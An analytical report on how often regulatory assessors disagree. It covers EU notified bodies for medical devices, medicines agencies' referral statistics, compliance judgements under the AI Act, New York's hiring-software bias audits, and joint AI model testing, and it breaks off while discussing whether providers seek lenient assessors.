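Conditions on certificates might be more informative than refusals, because a body that attaches one has usually found a specific gap in the evidence. The CORE-MD research project asked 40 notified bodies about certificates issued for high-risk implants between August 2012 and May 2021, and 13 replied. *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* (2025) reports "very large differences" between them. Three of the 13 had issued certificates with restrictions, which made up about 1% of the roughly 2,600 in the survey.

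Two bodies described seven such devices, including a surgical mesh, a leadless pacemaker and an implantable glucose sensor. The body had narrowed the intended purpose of four devices and required a follow-up study of patients after the other three went on sale. One body described three of its own follow-up studies. One led it to cancel the certificate, one let the device continue without restrictions, and the third was still under way. Bodies that never attach conditions give up this chance to reassess a device, and must either refuse a promising one or approve it despite the gap in the evidence.

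These differences are suggestive, but they may partly reflect which bodies received the novel devices that call for conditions. The data are also thin. *Report on conditions on certificates by notified bodies* (Aranda López, Dobrzynska and colleagues, 2024), the longer report on the same survey, notes that very few bodies could supply even their numbers of certificates and rejections. One body's estimate of 1,000 certificates accounts for well over a third of the total.

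The bodies in the CORE-MD survey had turned down 327 applications for high-risk implants, or about 11% of those they decided. The figure in the Commission's later survey was 2.8%, but it covers every kind of device and includes undecided applications, so the difference doesn't show that bodies have become more lenient.

Under the directives that preceded the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer could often rely on the record of a similar product. ICIJ reports that an all-metal hip by the American company Zimmer received its certificate in 2003 without clinical evidence of its own, because Zimmer argued that it sufficiently resembled hips already on sale. Individual assessors have considerable discretion in judging whether two devices are similar enough. The regulation raised the standard of clinical evidence by demanding more data, and expert panels now advise on some of the riskiest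 devices, but notified bodies still decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

A manufacturer has little chance to find out in advance what a particular notified body will accept. Notified bodies may not advise clients on their plans for gathering evidence, because doing so could create a conflict of interest. The CORE-MD researchers argue that the lack of early consultation has increased costs and delays. It also makes it hard to shop around sensibly, because a company can compare fees and timetables before signing a contract but may learn only a year later that its assessor wants another clinical study.

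### AI-based devices and their risk class

Assessors of software, including AI, may disagree about its risk class, which they must settle before reviewing the clinical evidence. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software belongs in class I, which normally requires no notified body.

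Software that marks suspected tumours on breast scans might belong in class III, because a missed cancer can kill. But if a radiologist also reads every scan, an assessor might reason that the software alone is unlikely to cause a death and accept class IIb or IIa. The manufacturer proposes the class and the notified body checks it. If they disagree, the national authority decides, but this procedure does not start if a manufacturer and a lenient body agree on a class that is too low.

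If a manufacturer successfully argues that its software belongs in class I, it avoids review by a notified body and, as a result, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk products. A disagreement over whether software is class I or IIa therefore matters more than one over whether it is IIa or IIb.

The Commission's survey confirms that classification is a problem, since it accounted for up to 85 refusals. But the survey's totals do not separate AI from other devices, so they cannot show whether bodies disagree more often about AI. They also count disputes between a body and a manufacturer, and do not show how a second body would have classified the same product.

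Assessors can also agree on a wrong classification, an error that Kahneman calls bias rather than noise. ICIJ reports that a German notified body certified cranberry capsules for urinary infections as a medical device, which let the maker advertise medical benefits when food law would have prohibited such claims. Bodies in France and the United Kingdom then approved similar products. The Commission eventually ruled that the active ingredient behaved more like a drug, so the products could not be medical devices.

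### The missing study

The closest thing to a second review of real files comes from RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, which examined the technical documentation of nine mesh implants for pelvic organ prolapse that Dutch hospitals were using in 2018. According to its *News related to "Medical devices"*, RIVM concluded in 2022 that the safety and performance of the implants "were not properly substantiated". Some manufacturers later told RIVM that their notified bodies had re-audited them and that their improved files now complied with the law.

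RIVM's review is stronger evidence than the fruit netting, because the products and files were real and the devices were already on the market. But RIVM is not a notified body, and it read the files after years of public concern about mesh, so it may have looked harder than a notified body normally would. Its finding also covered all nine implants, which suggests a weakness common to several assessors at least as much as a difference between them.

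Researchers could test this directly by sending the same files to several notified bodies without telling the assessors that it was a test. They could take 20 files from real devices, remove the manufacturers' names and plant serious faults in some of them. If ten bodies each assessed every file, researchers could compare 200 verdicts. The planted faults would show which bodies gave false passes, even when all ten agreed. Researchers should also record the risk class, the questions asked, any conditions and the time taken.

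Such a study would be expensive. At TÜV Austria's 2014 minimum of 80 hours per assessment, 200 assessments would take 16,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's work, and assessments probably take longer under the current regulation. Researchers could avoid much of this work by testing only the review of the clinical evaluation, which would also mean they didn't need a factory to audit.

The larger obstacle is the rule against applying to two notified bodies at once. The authorities that supervise these bodies would have to agree to an exception or run the test themselves. An open exercise, in which every body knows it is being compared, would be easier to hold, but assessors would probably take more care than usual, so the results would understate how much they differ in ordinary work.

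## How often do national medicines agencies disagree about the same medicine?

National medicines agencies rarely take a disagreement to a formal dispute. Between 2006 and 2013, 3.6% of the applications they handled together led to one, and most of the disputed medicines were licensed in the end. But disputes were more than three times as common for medicines with a full set of new evidence as for generics, and companies withdrew many applications before a dispute could start.

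### From first assessment to arbitration

The chapter *Mutual recognition procedure and decentralised procedure* in the EU's directive on medicines gives a company two ways to get a medicine licensed in several countries. In both, every agency receives an identical file. The mutual recognition procedure applies when one country has already licensed the medicine. That country acts as reference member state, and its agency has 90 days to prepare or update its assessment. In the decentralised procedure, no country has licensed the medicine, so the company picks a reference member state. That state's agency has 120 days to draft an assessment and the product information, which is the official text on what the medicine treats, in whom and at what dose.

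The other agencies then have 90 days to respond. They can object only if they see a potential serious risk to public health, which a 2006 Commission guideline defines as a significant probability that a serious hazard from the medicine, in its proposed use, will affect public health. Serious hazards include death, hospitalisation, lasting disability and birth defects. An agency that objects must explain its reasons in detail to the company and the other agencies, and the dispute goes to the coordination group, where each country has one representative.

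The group must let the company present its case during the 60 days of talks. If the dispute goes to arbitration, the European Medicines Agency's committee has another 60 days to give an opinion, but it may pause this period while the company prepares its explanations. The company may then ask the committee to re-examine its opinion. The countries involved have 30 days to comply with the Commission's binding decision. Agencies that have accepted the first assessment may license the medicine while arbitration continues.

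The agencies took decades to get this far. According to the law article *Mutual Recognition and the Ever-incomplete Internal Market for Pharmaceuticals*, companies made only 41 applications in eight years under the first joint procedure, which dates from 1975. Under its successor in the 1980s, countries objected in every case, and the joint committee's opinions were not binding. The mutual recognition procedure introduced binding arbitration in the 1990s, but companies avoided it by withdrawing their applications from any country that objected. A 2004 reform was meant to end that practice and also introduced the decentralised procedure.

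### The 377 referrals

Ebbers, Langedijk and colleagues (2015), in *An analysis of marketing authorisation applications*, counted 10,392 procedures that ended between January 2006 and December 2013. In 377 of them (3.6%), the agencies referred a dispute to the coordination group. The group settled 272 by consensus, and the other 105 went to arbitration.

Of the 272 applications settled by consensus, 33 failed, meaning that the agencies refused them or the company withdrew them. Another 37 failed in arbitration. These 70 failures make up 19% of the referrals and less than 1% of all procedures. In the other 307 cases, a medicine that at least one agency had called a potential serious risk to public health was licensed anyway. The objecting agency was not necessarily wrong, since the company may have answered the objection or accepted a narrower use.

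The 3.6% is also not the chance that a given pair of agencies disagrees, because one objection was enough to start a referral and a typical referred application involved eight countries besides the reference member state. If each of eight agencies independently objected to 0.5% of applications, about 4% of applications would meet at least one objection. Real agencies' decisions are not independent, because they all read the same first assessment, but the example illustrates how rarely each agency may have objected.

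Referrals fell from 14.5% of procedures in 2006 to 1.6% in 2013. Nearly all of the drop came by 2010, with 93 referrals in 2007, 15 in 2010 and 20 in 2013. Companies kept using the procedures. Agencies completed 827 in 2007, and the coordination group's statistics show 1,328 in 2019.

Ebbers and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to learning, with companies submitting better applications, agencies settling differences earlier, and guidance making it clearer what counts as a serious risk. But companies may also have learned to withdraw weak applications sooner or to avoid countries where they expected trouble. Or agencies may have stopped raising minor objections, in which case the remaining disputes should have been more serious and more of them should have ended in failure. The share that failed did rise, from 17% in 2006–2009 to 24% in 2010–2013, but the later period had only 70 referrals,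 so the rise could easily be due to chance.

Agencies can refer fewer applications and still apply the rules differently. From 2010 to 2013, they referred only about 1% of applications. Yet the consultancy EY, which examined the years 2010 to 2017 for the European Commission's *Study on the experience acquired as a result of the procedures* (2020), concluded that inconsistencies still made both procedures less predictable and less efficient for companies, and that timetables varied widely between countries.

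### What the agencies objected to

Two researchers independently sorted the objections into categories and settled their own disagreements by discussion.

| Main objection | Referrals | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of benefits and risks | 83 | 8 | 10% |
| Design of the clinical studies | 64 | 21 | 33% |
| Equivalence to an existing medicine | 64 | 21 | 33% |
| Product information and procedure | 40 | 2 | 5% |
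| Manufacturing quality and packaging | 38 | 3 | 8% |
| Several kinds of objection | 88 | 15 | 17% |

Generics made up 78% of all procedures. A company usually has to show that its generic delivers the active substance into the body in much the same way as the original medicine. In 39 referrals an agency argued that the company had not shown this equivalence, and 15 of those applications failed. Often the study was well designed but its results fell outside limits fixed in advance, which left the company little room to argue.

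Objections that called for more judgement were less likely to succeed. All 19 medicines that agencies challenged over specific safety concerns received a licence, as did 29 of the 30 challenged over the wording of the product information. Some agencies had probably stretched the definition of serious risk to get a wording change they wanted. A missing warning can be dangerous, but it is hard to believe that all 30 texts posed a risk of death or lasting disability.

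Agencies also disagreed more often about new evidence. They referred 10.5% of applications with a full dossier, meaning a complete set of the company's own evidence (63 of 600), but only 3.1% of generics (248 of 8,120). Applications with a full dossier were less likely to fail after referral, however. Four of the 63 failed (6%), compared with 50 of the 248 generics (20%). For AI systems, which have few fixed limits to meet, full dossiers are probably a better guide than generics.

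### Why mutual recognition led to more referrals

Agencies referred 242 of 2,822 mutual recognition cases (8.6%) but only 135 of 7,570 decentralised ones (1.8%). The simplest explanation is that under mutual recognition the reference member state has already licensed the medicine and agreed the product information, and is reluctant to change either. In a decentralised procedure, the other agencies can comment while the reference member state is still drafting the text. An Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice, quoted in *Mutual Recognition and the Ever-incomplete Internal Market for Pharmaceuticals*, compared the decentralised procedure to "cooking with friends" rather than sharing meals that somebody has already prepared.

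Companies may also behave differently in a decentralised procedure. They have no existing licence to defend, so when an agency raises doubts they can withdraw and apply again with different claims or in other countries. If so, the 1.8% figure would be low partly because some disagreements ended before anyone counted them.

Timing could also explain much of the gap, but not all of it. Mutual recognition cases outnumbered decentralised ones in 2006 and 2007, when referrals were most common. The yearly numbers of procedures and referrals allow a rough estimate of this effect. If the chance of a referral had depended only on the year, mutual recognition would have produced at most about 200 referrals (7% of its cases) and the decentralised procedure at least about 175 (2%). The actual numbers were 242 and 135.

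The mix of products may explain some of the rest. Ebbers and colleagues had only totals for the applications that nobody referred, so they could not compare the two procedures on similar medicines in the same year.

Reference member states do not seem to have approved worse medicines under mutual recognition, since 17% of those referrals ended in failure, slightly below the 21% for decentralised cases. This is consistent with the extra disputes coming from a reluctance to revise earlier decisions, although companies may also have fought harder to keep a licence they already held.

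### Denmark and Sweden

What happened after a referral depended heavily on which country had written the first assessment:

| Reference member state | Referrals | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 54 | 29 | 54% |
| Germany | 68 | 9 | 13% |
| United Kingdom | 51 | 6 | 12% |
| Netherlands | 81 | 4 | 5% |
| Sweden | 37 | 0 | 0% |
| All others | 86 | 22 | 26% |

Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between Sweden and Denmark. If every referral had the same 19% chance of failure, there would be about a 1 in 2,000 chance that none of Sweden's 37 failed, and Denmark's 29 failures would be far less likely. But this calculation assumes that the referrals are independent. Companies sometimes run several procedures for the same product, so one flawed study could cause several applications with the same reference member state to fail.

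Another possibility is that Denmark assessed riskier kinds of medicine. Countries tend to lead on different drug classes, and failure rates varied by class. Of the cardiovascular medicines referred, 26% failed, compared with 3% of medicines for cancer and the immune system. Respiratory medicines had the highest failure rate of any large class, at 30%. Even if all 54 Danish cases had been respiratory medicines, about 16 would have been expected to fail, but 29 did. Drug class is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though Danish cases may have had weaker studies within each class.

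The Danish agency may have been more lenient, approving medicines that other agencies had good reason to stop. The figures could also mean that it settled more minor disputes before referral, so that a larger share of its referrals involved serious flaws. Suppose two reference member states each face objections to 100 applications, of which 20 have a fatal flaw and 80 raise only minor points. If the first state settles 60 of the minor disputes before referral and the second settles none, 20 of the first state's 40 referrals will fail (50%), compared with 20 of the second's 100 (20%).

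Knowing how many of each country's approvals went unchallenged would help to separate these explanations. If other agencies objected to a large share of Denmark's assessments and most of the objections succeeded, leniency would be the more likely cause. Ebbers and colleagues could not calculate that share because they did not know the reference member state for applications without a referral. They found that the five named countries accounted for 78% of referrals and 69% of all existing licences under the two procedures, so as a group these countries had only slightly more disputes than expected for their workload.

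Applications that failed also involved fewer countries, typically five or six besides the reference member state, compared with eight for those that succeeded, although more agencies should mean more chances of a fatal objection. Ebbers and colleagues suggest that companies expecting trouble applied only in selected countries. This explanation doesn't address whether companies also seek out lenient reference member states.

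### Disagreements missing from the count

The coordination group does not report applications that companies withdraw before day 90 of mutual recognition or day 120 of a decentralised procedure. Ebbers and colleagues therefore sent a survey to 58 companies. Sixteen replied, describing 208 procedures, of which 23 (11%) had failed before any referral and 10 had led to a referral. If that failure rate held for all companies, more than 1,000 applications would have failed before a referral over the eight years, compared with the 70 that failed after one.

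Most of these early failures may not have been disagreements between agencies. In some cases the reference member state itself may have refused the medicine, and companies mostly gave reasons other than safety for withdrawing. The 19 medicines that companies withdrew from some countries but got licensed in others look more like hidden disagreements. The survey doesn't show whether the companies withdrew them because an agency was about to object or because they thought the market was too small.

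The sample is also small and lopsided. The European association of generics makers declined to take part, although its members' products dominate these procedures. Two other figures are somewhat reassuring, however. Agencies had referred about 5% of the surveyed procedures, close to the 3.6% in the full count, and a separate Dutch analysis found that 9.8% of decentralised applications filed in the Netherlands had failed.

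The count also leaves out medicines that agencies approved for fewer uses or fewer patients than the company had proposed, because Ebbers and colleagues recorded only whether a medicine received a licence. A medicine that lost half its intended patients in the coordination group therefore counts as a success. A record of approvals and refusals omits conditions on medical device certificates in the same way. About a fifth of the survey's respondents said their company had at least once decided not to sell a medicine in some country because of restrictions that agencies added during the procedure.

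National agencies licensed many older medicines separately and at different times, and ended up approving the same product for different illnesses, at different doses or with different warnings. The directive requires member states to submit a yearly list of medicines whose product information needs harmonising. The 377 referrals cover only new applications, so they do not include these differences.

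### What the 2026 reform changes

The European Parliament gave final approval to a rewrite of these rules on 25 November 2026, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines. The new directive enters into force on 23 December, and most of it will apply from December 2028.

The biggest change for disputes applies when the coordination group cannot agree. Currently, the case goes automatically to the European Medicines Agency's committee. Under the compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2026), the group instead sends the majority's position to the Commission, with an account of the dissenting views. The committee examines the case only if the Commission refers it, on its own initiative or on the group's recommendation.

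This should make some disputes shorter, but an agency that stands alone will lose its guaranteed scientific review. That review has mattered, since 37 of the 105 applications that went to arbitration ended in refusal. Ebbers and colleagues do not report how the coordination group's representatives were divided, so it is unclear how many of those 37 the majority would have licensed. Little will change if the majority usually agreed with the objectors, but if the objectors were often a minority of one or two, some medicines that the committee would have stopped may now be licensed.

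Other changes will affect how many disputes arise. In a decentralised procedure, the other agencies will have 75 days to respond to the first assessment instead of 90, and under mutual recognition they will have 60. Less time could reduce the number of objections, or increase it if agencies object because they have not finished checking. The reference member state will also be able to end a decentralised procedure early if the data are too poor, and the application will then count as withdrawn in every country. This would spare the other agencies some work, but some failed applications would no longer appear in the referral statistics.

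Companies will lose a little of their control over which agencies see the file. An agency that a company left out may ask to join within 30 days if its patients need the medicine and it can justify the request on public health grounds. The rule is mainly about access to medicines, but an agency that joins can also object.

### How often EU and US regulators agree

Neither the European Medicines Agency nor the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to accept the other's assessment. According to Pink Sheet's trade press report *EMA And FDA Claim 'High Concordance' In Approval Decisions*, the two agencies jointly studied 107 applications from 2014 to 2016 and found that they had made the same initial decision on 91% of them, which leaves about ten on which they differed.

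Only some of those ten were split verdicts. The agencies differed mainly because they drew different conclusions about efficacy from the same data, or because companies had submitted different clinical data to each. Only the first is a disagreement on the same evidence, so the true rate of split verdicts must be below 9%. These disagreements were mostly about whether the medicine worked, not whether it was safe. In Europe's mutual recognition system, an agency with doubts about efficacy can object only by presenting them as a serious risk to public health.

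If both agencies approve nearly every application, they will agree on most of them by chance, so the 91% agreement could overstate how closely their judgments match. If each had approved 90% of the applications, they would have agreed on 82% by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be 0.5. If each had approved 95%, chance agreement would have been 90.5% and kappa only about 0.05. The 91% is therefore compatible with anything from reasonable agreement to almost none on which medicines to refuse.

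The 9% measures something different from the 10.5% of full dossiers that European agencies referred. It comes from comparing two decisions on each medicine, whereas a European referral required at least one of several agencies to read another agency's assessment and object on the ground of a serious risk. Having several agencies able to object should make the European figure higher than it would be for a single pair, but the shared assessment and the strict legal ground should both lower it. European agencies working alone might well disagree on more than 10.5% of full dossiers.

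## How far do assessors of AI systems already disagree?

There are no known published cases of notified bodies reaching different verdicts on the same system under the AI Act, and the surveys of medical device bodies do not separate AI from other products. The evidence on AI assessors is therefore indirect, but most of it points to substantial disagreement. Legal experts who rated the same documents against the Act agreed only moderately. In New York, a city agency checked 32 companies under a law on hiring software and found one breach. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches.

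None of the available comparisons involves a decision quite like a notified body's, which rests on the full file and the provider's answers to questions. This table ranks them from the closest to the most distant:

| | Who assessed | What they had in common | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legal experts | Same document, same article of the AI Act | How likely the system was to comply |
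| 2 | Ethics experts and online tools | Same system, same Act | Risk class |
| 3 | Two public authorities in New York | Same companies, same city law | Number of likely breaches |
| 4 | Private bias auditors in New York | Same city law, mostly different software | Bias statistics, with no pass mark |
| 5 | Testers of general-purpose models | Same model, often different tests | Scores, with no legal requirement to meet |

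### Legal experts reading the same documents

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can judge compliance with the AI Act by comparing their verdicts with those of humans. Providers rarely publish their technical documentation, so the researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts of such documentation for fictional high-risk systems, including software for credit scoring, hiring and supervising exams. Each excerpt concerned one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and cybersecurity. They steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

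The six experts were law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers who were interested in regulation and had attended a training session on the Act. Three of them read each excerpt and scored its probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Krippendorff's alpha for their scores was 0.651. Alpha uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa, but it can handle more than two raters and count near misses as partial agreement. Marino and colleagues call this agreement moderate and too low for strong conclusions.

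Much of the disagreement came from differences in strictness (level noise). One expert had an average bias of −0.9 points and another of +0.6. Without these two, alpha would have been 0.786. For an excerpt that deserved a 3, the stricter expert would typically have given about 2 and the more lenient one 3 or 4. With a pass mark of 3, the stricter expert would typically have failed the excerpt and the more lenient one would have passed it.

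Differences in strictness do not explain all of the disagreement. Three experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5 to an excerpt about risk management in a credit-scoring system, and this four-point gap is far larger than either bias. On average, the experts disagreed most about training data and about accuracy and cybersecurity, where the Act's wording is especially open to interpretation.

Notified bodies would probably agree more than these experts on any single requirement. They employ specialists, can ask the provider for missing information, and may have harmonised standards that did not exist when the experts worked in 2025. But the excerpts probably included more clear-cut cases than a notified body sees, and alpha tends to be higher when cases differ widely. Nearly half of the 360 scores were a 1 or a 5. Companies that pay for an assessment have usually tried to comply, so real files may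 lie closer to the borderline.

A notified body must also judge every requirement, and one unmet requirement is enough for a refusal, so two bodies that agree about most of a file can still reach different verdicts. If two bodies agreed 90% of the time on each of five articles, and each agreement were independent, they would agree on all five only 59% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because a body that is strict about data is probably strict about accuracy too.

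Marino and colleagues gave ten language models the same task and compared each model's scores with the experts' median. Agreement, measured by a form of kappa that penalises large gaps more heavily, ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The median of three scores smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to match than any one expert's score, and these results do not show that Gemini is more reliable than a human expert. A fair comparison would also measure each expert against the median of the others.

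The models differed in strictness too. On average, o3 mini's scores were 0.74 points above the experts' median, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were 0.23 points below it. Asking another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical made it less lenient, but its scores then matched the experts' less well in other respects. These models are now old, but two notified bodies that relied on different models to review files might still differ in strictness for that reason alone.

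### Which risk class a system belongs to

A system's risk class under the EU AI Act determines whether the requirements for high-risk systems apply to it. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026), five AI ethics experts classified two open-source systems. All five classed a tool that ranks job applicants' CVs as high-risk. The other system outlines structures in medical scans and predicts body statistics from them. Three experts classed it as high-risk, one thought the Act prohibited it, and one could not tell.

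The researchers chose the scanning tool because its classification was open to dispute, so this split does not show how common such disagreements are. The tool's class depended on whether it performs biometric categorisation, and two experts commented that the documentation alone did not support the view that it does. A notified body could have asked the provider about this. The experts were not lawyers, and they had seen the class that the researchers' own software proposed, which may have led some of them to choose it.

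The experts also rated 37 requirements that the software had drafted for the two systems. When two experts rated the correctness of the same requirement, they agreed 91% of the time on whether it passed. Yet alpha was slightly below zero, because nearly all the scores were high and the few low ones rarely coincided. A sixth expert, who completed only part of the exercise, gave low marks for clarity to 9 of 17 requirements. Each of the other five gave low marks to at most one of those 17. The main figures exclude the sixth expert, so they understate how much strictness can vary.

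A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, rated the same 37 requirements. It agreed with the experts' majority verdict that each one was correct, but a model that approved everything would have done the same. On clarity, it matched the majority verdict for 31 requirements, while a model that approved everything would have matched it for 35.

Small companies may get their first opinion on risk class from a free online tool. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of these tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. One classed a system as prohibited if the user said it performed real-time biometric identification. Another asked specifically about such identification in public places for law enforcement, which is closer to what the Act prohibits. A company that recognises its own staff at the office door could therefore get different answers from the two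 tools about the same system.

One of the tools, a chatbot, classed one system as prohibited when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o and as high-risk, the correct answer, when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. Tao and colleagues did not calculate how often the 12 tools agreed. That would be difficult because about 65% of the sentences in an average report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely".

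Part of the difficulty is the legal text itself. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 employees of a large company classify AI systems with a web-based questionnaire. The employees struggled with the Act's definitions and scope, though clear explanations and practical examples helped. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into three categories, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.69. They agreed most about requirements to produce documents and least about those concerning AI-specific risks. Judging an actual system against these requirements is probably harder than sorting them.

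### Two reviews of the same companies in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Each year an employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias and publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the software.

For each sex and ethnic group, the auditor calculates the share of applicants that the software selects, or the share that it scores above the median. Dividing each group's share by the highest group's share gives the impact ratio (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). If the software selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an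 employer that publishes a lower ratio can still comply.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a critical review of that enforcement. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department found one issue of non-compliance in bias audits published by 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential issues in the same set. Those 17 issues could come from far fewer than 17 employers.

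Method probably explains much of the gap. The department had an investigation workbook and could consult the city's technology office, but the Comptroller found that it used neither when it reviewed the 32 companies. Other differences may have come from judgement. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, data and methods, and public posting. Reviewers can easily settle whether a company has posted a summary on its website, but they may disagree in good faith about whether an auditor is independent enough.

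Nobody has established which review was more accurate. If all 17 potential violations were real, the department had missed at least 16. The state auditors were also checking the department's work, which gave them a reason to look hard for anything it had overlooked. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations but declined to investigate all the potential violations fully. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits under this law and may benefit from stricter enforcement.

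The department may find more breaches today. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more aggressive enforcement under a new commissioner, with more money and staff, although the description is of the department's work in general.

These enforcement reviews checked whether employers had obtained and published proper audits. The reviewers did not test the hiring software or certify it for sale. The reviews are still a useful comparison for notified bodies, which also work largely from documents. A reviewer who checks that a document exists will find fewer faults than one who checks how its author reached the conclusions.

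### How private bias auditors differ

Companies choose and pay New York's private auditors, as they do notified bodies but not the public authorities. Gerchick and colleagues searched for all published audits up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits by 11 auditors.

The auditors used different kinds of data. Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, sometimes pooled from several employers. Another 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records, and the source was unclear in the rest. Some test data were almost worthless. In one case, the auditor gave imaginary applicants random scores, which will usually show little bias whatever the software does. In another, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

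When an audit pools data from several employers, the result may not apply to the one that publishes it, because employers can set their own cut-off scores for the same software. An employer could even rely on an audit that contained none of its own data.

Auditors also interpreted the impact ratio differently. Under the law, they should compare each group with the most successful one, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. Gerchick and colleagues attribute this mainly to different views about which groups could serve as the comparison group. If software selects 60% of a very small ethnic group, 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, an auditor who compares everyone with the small group reports a ratio of 0.67 for Black applicants. An auditor who considers that group too small compares Black applicants with white applicants and reports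 0.8, which just meets the usual threshold.

Auditors could also disagree over missing data, because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing information belonged to the group in question, and 28% could if those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others. The first assumption is deliberately extreme, but the true ratios may be well below the published ones. An auditor who withheld a conclusion when much of the data was missing would often disagree with one who left out the applicants with missing information.

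The law does not require a verdict, but auditors sometimes gave one. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, even when most applicants' backgrounds were unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool, but companies might have withheld bad results or fixed their software before publishing.

These findings don't show how often auditors reach different verdicts on the same system, because the 11 auditors mostly examined different software. Companies that published audits for both 2023 and 2024 almost always used the same auditor, so repeated audits offer little comparison. The variation in method is unsurprising, because New York's rules let the auditor decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). The AI Act leaves many similar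 choices to notified bodies, which must also decide whether the system passes.

### Tests of general-purpose models

Governments have set up AI safety institutes to test the most capable general-purpose models, and some institutes have tested models together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' first finding from a pilot exercise was that small differences in method can greatly affect results. Its members had helped one another debug their code and analyse the results. Competing notified bodies that do not share their test procedures would probably find it harder to notice such differences.

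The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

The exercise also compared safety across languages. The UK AI Security Institute reports that agents passed about 40% of the tests in English, slightly more than the average for other languages. But the results varied by model and risk, and agents sometimes did worse in English. One of the two models passed about 57% in its best language, and the other about 35%. An assessor who tested only in English could therefore reach a different verdict from one who tested in the languages the system's users will speak.

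The choice of task seems to matter even more. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, pass rates reached about 99%. Pass rates for agents reached 60–70% at best, and only for a few combinations of model and risk. The two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, so the task may not account for the whole gap. Still, an assessor who only chatted with a system might approve it, while one who tested it as an agent might refuse it.

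These differences come mainly from the methods used, as does the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. Evaluators can reduce such differences by agreeing on languages, tasks and setups in advance. That would not have settled the disagreement between SemiAnalysis and Zvi Mowshowitz over how well aligned the model is, because they differed over which of its behaviours mattered most, which is largely a matter of judgement. Notified bodies should have less room for such judgement, because the AI Act does not let a system make up for failing one requirement by doing well on another.

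## Do providers choose the more lenient assessor?

In some markets, customers reward lenient assessors, and assessors become more lenient in response. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in India and vehicle inspections in Chile and New York. Companies that sell medicines and medical devices have the opportunity and some motive to look for a lenient assessor, but it is unclear how often they do. Under the AI Act, providers have barely begun to choose assessors.

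### What assessor shopping requires

Assessor shopping means choosing or switching assessors to get an easier verdict. It requires that assessors differ in strictness, that providers can find out how they differ, that providers are free to choose or switch, and that assessors gain from winning providers' business.

Most of these conditions are likely to hold under the AI Act. Providers can choose among notified bodies throughout the EU, and the bodies depend on fees for their income. The bodies will probably also differ in strictness, given how much legal experts disagreed when they judged the same documents. The condition least likely to hold is that providers know which bodies are more lenient. No notified body has much of a record under the Act yet, and most of what happens in an assessment is confidential. But a company with many products learns something from each assessment, and a consultant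 who prepares files for several clients can compare more bodies than any one client could. Shopping may therefore be rare at first and become more common as providers and consultants learn how the bodies differ.

Choosing an assessor for its price, speed or expertise is not shopping in this sense. A company whose software detects tumours has good reason to prefer a body that employs radiologists, even if they ask harder questions. But a superficial review is also quick and cheap, so a provider that only wants a fast assessment may end up with a lenient one.

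Fear of losing clients may also make assessors more lenient, even if no provider switches. Low rates of switching are therefore weak evidence that competition for clients hasn't made assessors lenient. The New York employers that kept the same bias auditor from year to year may have done so because the auditor was good or because it was undemanding.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and send a report to the state regulator.

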